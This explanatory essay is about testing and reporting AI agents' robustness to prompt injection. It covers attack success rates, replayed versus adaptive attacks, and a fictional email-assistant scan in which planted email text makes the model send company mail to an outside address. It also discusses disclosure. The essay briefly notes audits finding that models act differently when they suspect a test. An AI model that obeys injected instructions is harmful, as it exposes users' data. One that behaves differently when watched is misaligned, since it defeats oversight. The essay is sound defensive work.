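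The newer Claude models do considerably better on this kind of test. Schneier on Security reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0 per cent of cases against Opus 5, 2.6 per cent against Mythos 5 and 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark. The rate for the earlier Opus 4.8 was 5.5 per cent. The difference of 0.6 percentage points between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is good evidence that Opus 5 is more robust only if the test covered enough scenarios. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the external injection benchmark.

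These low rates may still understate how vulnerable the models are. Damianakis and Psounis report that Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the public competition. If the attacks don't change in response to the target, 15 attempts are just 15 known attacks, and someone writing new ones for the model could succeed more often. Anthropic warns in its Opus 5.5 system card that fixed datasets can create "a false sense of security", and it also runs adaptive tests. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 gives adaptive results too, with a budget of 150 attempts. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi and colleagues describe running a suite of adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future Gemini versions. This makes it easier to compare Gemini models with one another, but not with a competitor's models.

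A single overall rate would also hide differences between the settings an agent works in. In a constrained coding environment, attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded, even with 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. With a graphical interface, their success rate reached the 78.6 per cent in the table. A developer of an email assistant would learn little from the coding result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has separate results for coding, computer use and browser use, along with external red-teaming and a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses.

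The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for that success rate is 0 to about 2.9 per cent. If attacks worked in one scenario in 50, a test of this size would still have about a 7 per cent chance of finding none. The result is good evidence of a large improvement, but it falls well short of showing that the problem is solved, especially for an agent that opens thousands of pages a day.

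A model can improve on one measure and get worse on another. Damianakis and Psounis cite a finding from the Opus 5.5 card that training against injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that the user had pasted. A test limited to tool results would have recorded only the improvement. Results can also depend on the number of turns. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report for the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models with single prompts and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently in each. These tests covered general safety rather than tool-call injection, but they are a reason not to choose a model by a single score.

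### Random variation and replayed attacks

A hosted model may give different responses to the same input. Testers who run an open model themselves can reduce this variation, as Damianakis and Psounis did by making Qwen3.6-35B always choose the most probable next token. They ran the hosted model, Haiku 5.5, with the provider's default settings.

Variation between runs makes it hard to confirm that a weakness is gone. Suppose an attack works in one run out of six, which is about how often the universal attacks worked on the GPT-5 pairs they broke. If a developer retests it six times after an update, there is about a one-in-three chance that the attack will fail every time even though nothing has changed. Reducing that chance below 5 per cent takes 17 runs.

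Replaying only the attacks that once worked also biases the result. With model B, any attack that succeeded did so by luck and has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding again. A developer who replayed all the successful attacks after an update would see 95 per cent of them fail, and could easily credit the update. A proper comparison runs the same attacks the same number of times on both versions, ideally in the same week. If the old version is no longer available, the developer needs results from repeated runs made before the update.

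### Updates, filters and different products

A provider can also change a hosted model, or the software around it, without telling the tester. Google, for example, states in a post on its Workspace products that it continuously improves the defences against indirect injection. A success rate measured last month may therefore not apply to the current product. Damianakis and Psounis record model versions and dates for this reason, and they have released every injection that AutoPI generated so that others can score the attacks again.

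A hosted model can even change during a scan. On Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's broad strategy took about six hours and PIMiner took 53 hours. If the provider switched on a new filter halfway through, the final success rate would average results from two different targets. Running a small fixed set of attacks and ordinary tasks at the beginning and end would reveal only a large change.

A second difficulty is that a provider's filter, like an application's permission check, can stop an attack that the model would have followed. A developer's own application may run without that filter or with different settings. VentureBeat reports that safeguards reduced the success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent for Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface. The first figure is useful for judging the model and the second for judging the protected system. A filter might also respond to the scan itself,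 for instance by blocking an account that sends hundreds of suspicious requests in an hour, a response that an attacker who sent one email would not trigger.

The same model can behave differently in a consumer product and through the developer interface. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 compares the two and finds that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer service, made the model better at handling harmful requests. The comparison covered only requests from users, so it doesn't measure how much a system prompt helps against injections, but it does show that a provider's product may be safer than the model developers get without those instructions.

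Products can add protections outside the model too. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google's protections for Gemini remove suspicious links, prevent external images from loading and ask the user to confirm risky actions. A test through the developer interface would normally miss all of these, so its success rate may not apply to the product. Applying a consumer product's success rate to the developer interface is more dangerous, because a developer who reads that the rate is low may assume that an application built on the same model has the same protections.

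A success rate for one hosted product need not hold for another, even when both use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable has the stronger ones for cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards are meant to prevent misuse by the user, but they might also block an injection that asks the agent to run an exploit.

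Another problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit of Mythos 5.2 in which investigators examined the model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of the audit's transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audit did not test injection, but a simulated mailbox full of invented colleagues may also be easy to recognise as a test. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, injections will succeed less often in the scan than in real use.

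### How much should a test attacker know?

Most of the adaptive tests described here favour the attacker. Damianakis and Psounis call their assumptions "deliberately permissive" and say that Anthropic uses similar ones in its adaptive coding and computer-use tests. They mainly argue that weak attackers stop finding anything as models improve. If every model has a success rate of zero, the scan can't show which is more robust or what still needs fixing. A knowledgeable attacker with many attempts is the most likely to find any remaining weakness.

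Hofer and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Tool descriptions and system prompts often leak, so a defence that depends on their secrecy may fail suddenly.

Hosted models also give attackers a way to practise. Anyone can open an account, build an imitation of the victim's email assistant and test injections on it in private. The victim then sees only the attack that worked best. Assuming 500 attempts seems reasonable if 499 of them take place on the attacker's own account, though it would seem absurd if each one were an email to the same employee. The imitation will differ from the real assistant, so some attacks that work on it will fail against the real one.

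Damianakis and Psounis concede the objection that the resulting numbers don't estimate real-world risk. The risk to a company depends on what a real attacker knows, how often anyone sends the company an injection, whether the assistant reads it, whether a permission check stops the action, how much damage the action would do, and how soon somebody notices the attempts. A scan measures none of these except perhaps the permission check, so an ASR@500 of 40 per cent does not mean that 40 per cent of a company's assistants will be hijacked.

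A success rate measured under assumptions that favor the attacker is not necessarily the worst case. AutoPI cannot use altered images or choose where to place an injection, so an attacker with less information but more freedom might succeed where it fails. Damianakis and Psounis therefore don't present their rates as an upper bound.

The objection rules out using a generous ASR@k to forecast losses, but not using it to find weaknesses or compare models under the same conditions. A better starting point for a forecast is the success rate of a single attack by someone who doesn't know the user's task, though the developer must also estimate how many attacks will arrive. If an attacker sends the same poisoned email to 10,000 users of an assistant and the attack succeeds against 0.5 per cent of those whose assistant reads it, up to 50 people could lose data even though each was attacked only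 once.

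## What should a report to developers contain?

A report should contain individual findings and a summary of the whole scan. Each finding should describe one failure in enough detail for developers to reproduce it, because they can't tell what to repair from a success rate of 6 per cent alone. The summary should cover unsuccessful attacks as well as successful ones, so that developers can see how common failures are when deciding whether the application is ready for release.

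In 2024, the scanners differed in what they reported. Brokman and colleagues found that garak reported every prompt, reply and verdict. Giskard sorted the failed cases by type of attack and included the evaluator's explanations. PyRIT had no formal report, although testers could easily access its conversations and success rates.

| Item | In a finding | In a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Versions of the model and application, and the date | The same, plus any change during the scan |
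| Tools and permissions | The misused tool and what it could do | Every tool the target could call |
| Safeguards | The check that failed or was missing | All filters and confirmation steps, on or off |
| Scenario | The user's request, the attacker's goal and the place of entry | The number of each and how the tester chose them |
| Outcome | The observed call with its arguments, and its effect | Counts of forbidden calls and of actual effects |
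| Frequency | How often the same attack works when repeated | ASR per attempt and ASR@k, with intervals |
| Evaluator | The evidence for this verdict | The kind of evaluator and its accuracy on a hand-checked sample |
| Attempt budget | How many attempts came before this one | Attempts per scenario and what the attacker could see |
| Coverage | The class of injection | Classes tried, classes that succeeded and anything left out |
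| Benign utility | Whether the user still got the requested result | The share of legitimate tasks completed without an attack |

### A fictional report on the email assistant

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's email assistant runs on a hosted model, Model M, and can fetch, send and delete mail, mark messages as read and invite people to meetings. The tester combines each of 12 user tasks with each of five attacker goals to make 60 scenarios. The hostile text is in an email's subject line in half the scenarios and in the body in the rest. An attacker model makes ten attempts at each scenario, continuing even after a success, and reads the tool calls after each attempt.

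| Summary | |
|---|---|
| Target | Email assistant 3.2 on Model M, version of 2 November; tested 9 to 11 November |
| Safeguards | Provider's standard filter on; confirmation only for meeting invitations |
| Successful attempts | 36 of 600 (6%) |
| Scenarios broken within ten attempts | 15 of 60 (25%, with a 95% interval of 16% to 37%) |
| Evaluator | State check on the mailbox and outgoing mail |
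| Accuracy of the evaluator | Of 38 flagged attempts, a reviewer rejected two; a random 100 of the other 562 contained no missed success |
| Coverage | Tried five of the six PIATLAS classes and succeeded with three; no images, hostile tool descriptions or attacks spread over several days |
| Benign utility | 54 of 60 runs (90%), five for each user task |

The reviewer's sample leaves some doubt about the 6 per cent figure. The reviewer found no missed successes in 100 attempts, but the 95 per cent Wilson interval extends to 3.7 per cent. The state check could therefore have missed about 21 successes among the 562 attempts, which would put the true rate at 9.5 per cent.

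One of the findings describes the supplier's email.

| Finding F-1 | |
|---|---|
| User's request | Summarise the newest message from a supplier |
| Attacker's goal | Get a copy of the message sent to an outside address |
| Place of entry | The body of the supplier's email |
| Observed call | The sending tool, with the outside address as the only recipient |
| Observed effect | The test mail server received the copy, and the employee got an ordinary summary |
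| Frequency | Two of ten attempts succeeded; one of the two texts then worked in 7 of 20 repeats (35%, with an interval of 18% to 57%) |
| Missing safeguard | The sending tool accepts any address and asks for no confirmation |
| Attack text | Withheld; available to named security contacts at the developer and the provider |

A developer can start work on F-1 without the attack text, because the finding identifies the tool, the argument and the missing check. The retest requires the text.

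### Thirty-six successes, two causes

If the tester filed a finding for every success, the developer would receive 36, most of them repetitive. AVID, a public database of AI failures, keeps two kinds of record for this reason. According to AVID's *Database*, a "report" documents one occurrence with its evidence, and a "vulnerability" documents a failure that recurs. A scan report can similarly group the successes by cause.

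A practical rule is to group two successful attacks together if one change would stop both. Similar wording is a poor guide because differently worded attacks may exploit the same fault. The fictional tester groups successful attacks by the attacker's goal and by entry point. Each goal has 12 scenarios and 120 attempts, split evenly between the two entry points.

| Attacker's goal | What the application allows | Successes through the subject line | Successes through the body | Scenarios broken | Severity |
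|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send company mail outside | Any address, no confirmation | 6 | 3 | 4 | High |
| Send a colleague a hostile link | Any address, no confirmation | 2 | 1 | 2 | High |
| Mark an urgent message as read | No confirmation; the message stays in the inbox | 14 | 7 | 7 | Medium |
| Delete an invoice | No confirmation; recoverable for 30 days | 2 | 1 | 2 | Low |
| Invite an outsider to a meeting | Only after the employee confirms | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low |
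| Total | | 24 | 12 | 15 | |

Attacks through the subject line succeeded twice as often as attacks through the body, probably because the application copies the subject line of each fetched email into the user's message, as its logs show. The model then receives a stranger's words as if the employee had typed them. Zhao and colleagues warned about the same kind of fault in the software around OpenClaw. The application correctly passes the body as a tool result, so in the 12 successful attacks through the body, the model failed to ignore planted instructions.

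To check this diagnosis, the tester can move the subject lines into the tool result, change nothing else, and rerun those scenarios. If attacks through the subject line still succeed twice as often, the cause is something else.

### Why the commonest failure isn't the most severe

Marking a message as read accounts for 21 of the 36 successes, more than twice as many as sending company mail outside. But it is less serious, because the employee can still find the urgent message, whereas nobody can recall a confidential email from an attacker's mailbox. The three deletions get a low rating only because the application keeps deleted mail for 30 days. If deletion were permanent, they would deserve a high rating. Giskard's *What the Scan Looks For* also ties the severity of an injection to what the agent has permission to reach.

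The report should include the invitations the model requested, even though none were sent. Suppose the model requested an invitation in one of every eight attempts and the scripted employee declined each time. The developer would then know that the confirmation step is the only protection, and that removing it to save employees a click would expose them.

Frequency matters too, especially for an assistant with thousands of users. It just can't replace the question of what happens when an attack works.

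Software teams usually rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to fixed questions about access and damage into a number from 0 to 10. CVSS suits injections poorly because it has no field for how often an attack works, such as 7 of 20 repeats, and because the damage depends on the tools and permissions each developer adds. A single score for Model M would be too high for an application that only reads mail and too low for one that pays invoices.

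OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, is developing a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 starts from a CVSS score and adjusts it with ten factors that can amplify an agent's risk, along with allowances for the threat and for existing mitigations. The document includes a caveat about ordinal scales, where "high" is worse than "medium" by an unknown amount. A score calculated from such ratings looks more precise than it is. I would put the action, the permission and the repeat rate next to any score, so that a developer who disagrees with the score can still use the report.

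### Who can fix what

The model provider can retrain the model and change the filters on its service. The application developer decides which tools the model gets, what they may do, where outside text goes in the conversation and when to ask the user. A tool's owner, who may work for another company, controls the tool's description, the arguments it accepts and the checks it makes before acting.

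In the fictional report, only the application developer can fix the subject lines. The provider should receive the 12 injections that succeeded through the body, because they may affect other applications that use Model M. The owner of the sending tool could help with both groups by adding a list of permitted recipients.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends putting protections as close to the action as possible. An application that posts to social media should ask for the user's approval inside the component that does the posting. The system that receives a request should decide whether to allow it instead of leaving that to the model, because a hijacked model can't override a check made by another program.

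### Retraining, permissions or confirmation

Retraining helps every application that uses the model, and the gains can be large. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed its hardest test of direct injection one-sixth as often as its best production model of four months earlier. But an application developer can't order a retraining and may have to wait months for one. Retraining also lowers the chance of failure without eliminating it. As OpenAI scaled up its attacker's training, it found new threats that broke existing models. The choice of training attacks matters too, since PIPETTE showed that training on a larger collection of working attacks doesn't necessarily protect a model better.

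Narrower permissions can take effect the same day. If the sending tool rejects every address outside the employee's contacts, F-1 can't succeed as described, however persuasive the planted text is. But the assistant becomes less useful, because it can no longer write to a new customer. The model also remains as easy to mislead as before, so it will still misuse whatever the permissions allow.

A confirmation step keeps the function available but lets the employee decide whether to run it. It works only if the employee sees and reads the real recipient and contents, taken directly from the tool call. If the confirmation message shows the model's description of the email instead, it could repeat the attacker's false explanation. Busy employees may approve requests out of habit, so confirmations are best kept for actions that are rare or hard to undo.

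An agent may also bypass the usual confirmation prompt by acting through an application that the developer never gave it as a tool. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from a US non-profit research organisation, notes in its July version that an agent can trigger an action in another installed application by opening a special link.

For the email assistant, I would first correct the subject lines and restrict the recipients, then require confirmation before mail leaves the company. Retraining by the provider would also help, but the developer shouldn't rely on it.

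### Why a fix needs both a retest and new attacks

Suppose the developer moves the subject lines into the tool result and limits the sending tool to known contacts. The tester replays each of the 36 successful attacks five times on both versions of the application. The attacks succeed in 63 of 180 runs on the old version (35 per cent) and 6 of 180 on the new one (3 per cent). Testing only the new version could make the fix look better than it is, because attacks that first succeeded by luck can fail on replay even without the fix.

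The replay shows that the changes stopped most of the old attacks. The tester also runs a new search with the original budget, because the replay can't show what an attacker would do next.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks, replayed | 63 of 180 (35%) | 6 of 180 (3%) |
| New search, successful attempts | 36 of 600 (6%) | 12 of 600 (2%) |
| New search, scenarios broken | 15 of 60 (25%) | 8 of 60 (13%) |
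| Benign utility | 54 of 60 (90%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |

Four of the 12 new successes send mail outside the company, all to the supplier's address. The tool accepts this address because the supplier is a known contact, and the attacker already has access to the supplier's mailbox. The developer had blocked the address in F-1 without considering where else the attacker could read the mail, and replaying the old attacks would not have revealed this gap.

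The fall from 15 broken scenarios to eight could partly be chance. Benign utility dropped by three runs, also a small difference, but the tool rejected new customers' addresses in all three, according to the logs, so the loss is real. A confirmation step for mail to outsiders would address both problems, provided the employee notices that the assistant is about to send the supplier somebody else's email.

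### What garak's files contain

A tester who uses garak can find much of the evidence for such a report in its logs. Garak writes a report file and a hit log for each run, and keeps a debugging log that continues across runs. The hit log is convenient for writing findings, but it omits failed attempts, so it isn't enough to calculate a success rate.

garak's *Reporting* describes the detailed file. Each attempt has a status that shows whether garak had not yet sent it, had received a reply or had also evaluated the reply. In scans organised by the attacker's intent, garak counts replies that it could not score separately. An intent for which no reply was usable appears as 0/0, which prevents a reader from mistaking it for perfect resistance.

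By default, garak calculates confidence intervals for its success rates when it has at least 30 results. The intervals account for a detector's mistakes only if someone has measured its accuracy. Otherwise garak assumes the detector is perfect, and the intervals will usually be too narrow. A report that includes these intervals should state whether the detector's accuracy was measured.

Garak also produces a web page with grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), some based on the target's own results and some on a comparison with other recently tested systems. A good relative grade may only mean that the other systems did badly. When garak combines grades, it keeps the lowest instead of averaging them, so higher grades don't hide a serious failure.

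### Risk labels and how they go out of date

Labels from public lists help developers find related cases and known remedies. Garak tags its probes with entries from OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications, AVID, the EU AI Act and CWE, a catalogue of software weakness types. It can group results by one of these lists.

An OWASP risk number is ambiguous without the edition, because the numbering changes. Garak's agent_breaker probe has tags for OWASP risks 1, 7 and 8 but gives no year. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists risk 7 in the 2026 edition as misinformation and risk 8 as hidden context exposure, and the probe isn't designed to test either. The tags appear to follow the 2023 edition, where risk 7 was insecure plugin design and risk 8 was excessive agency. Excessive agency was sixth in the 2025 edition, which the probe links to, and is third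 in the 2026 edition.

OWASP (2026) links its new edition to MITRE ATLAS, CWE and a separate list for agents, published in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). In the agent list, F-1 belongs under goal hijack (ASI01) because the attacker redirects the assistant, and arguably also under tool misuse (ASI02) because the attacker misuses a legitimate tool. The closest match in ATLAS, MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, is more specific. It covers an agent that sends data to an attacker through an apparently legitimate action, and gives sending emails as an example.

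ATLAS also rates how well established each technique is. The July version rates direct injection as "realized" and indirect injection one step lower, as "demonstrated". These ratings describe the technique in general, so they aren't a reason to rate F-1 lower. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS now has monthly releases, so a report should also give the version for its ATLAS labels.

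Rankings cannot replace a severity rating either. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's 2026 list but would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop injections, so few successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if damaging injections were still rare.

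### Where to send a finding, and what to test

A tester should normally report to the application developer first, then to the provider or tool owner if the cause lies with them. OpenAI did this after GPT-Red broke the vending-machine agent. Some providers also run bug bounties, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 5. Each programme sets its own scope, so a tester should check whether it covers injections and what evidence it requires.

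The CVE system, which assigns reference numbers to publicly known software flaws, suits a fault in a particular product. For example, EchoLeak, an injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that OWASP uses as its example of goal hijack, is CVE-2025-32711. The fictional subject-line fault could also fit the system if the assistant were a product that other companies used. The model's tendency to obey text in an email body fits less well, because every model has it to some degree and no single patch removes it.

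AVID accepts reports of failures in hosted models as well as in applications. An older edition of garak's *Reporting* page explains how to convert a scan into AVID's format, and garak's *Reporting hits* gives two options, filing by hand or building the report automatically. Because the database is public, a tester should first contact whoever can fix the flaw. The tester should also check an automatically built report for attack text and private data.

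One injection may affect several providers, and a provider that learns of it doesn't have to tell the others. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared way to send each report to everyone affected.

The tester needs permission before scanning, because owning the email assistant doesn't give its developer the right to attack the provider's filters or another company's tool. A provider's terms may restrict attempts to get round its safeguards, and the provider may mistake an automated scan for abuse and suspend the account. The permission should be in writing and cover the accounts, tools, dates and number of requests. The tester should also use test mailboxes to keep strangers' data out of the logs.

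### Should testers publish the attack text?

Publication lets other people check the result. Shaw had to examine how an existing test worked to find that most of its attacks never reached the model. Developers of other applications can also use a published attack to test for the same weakness.

But an attacker can use the same text without having to search for a working attack. The danger is greatest for universal attacks, which an attacker can reuse by changing only the goal. A provider can update a hosted model for all its customers at once, but developers have to fix faults like the subject-line one separately in each application, and some may never do so. Publishing the attacks also makes them less useful as a test once providers train on them.

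Dziemian and colleagues released their scenarios but kept most of the successful attacks private. For F-1, the tester could publish the scenario, the state check, the counts and the class of injection, and share the injection text only with the developer, the provider and an independent reviewer who agrees to keep it private. That seems the better default while an attack still works. The case for releasing the text is much stronger once the fix has passed its retest and the attack no longer works on other current models.

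Restricted sharing still has a drawback, because whoever holds the attacks chooses who may check the results. If a provider shares the attacks with nobody, customers have to take its success rates on trust.
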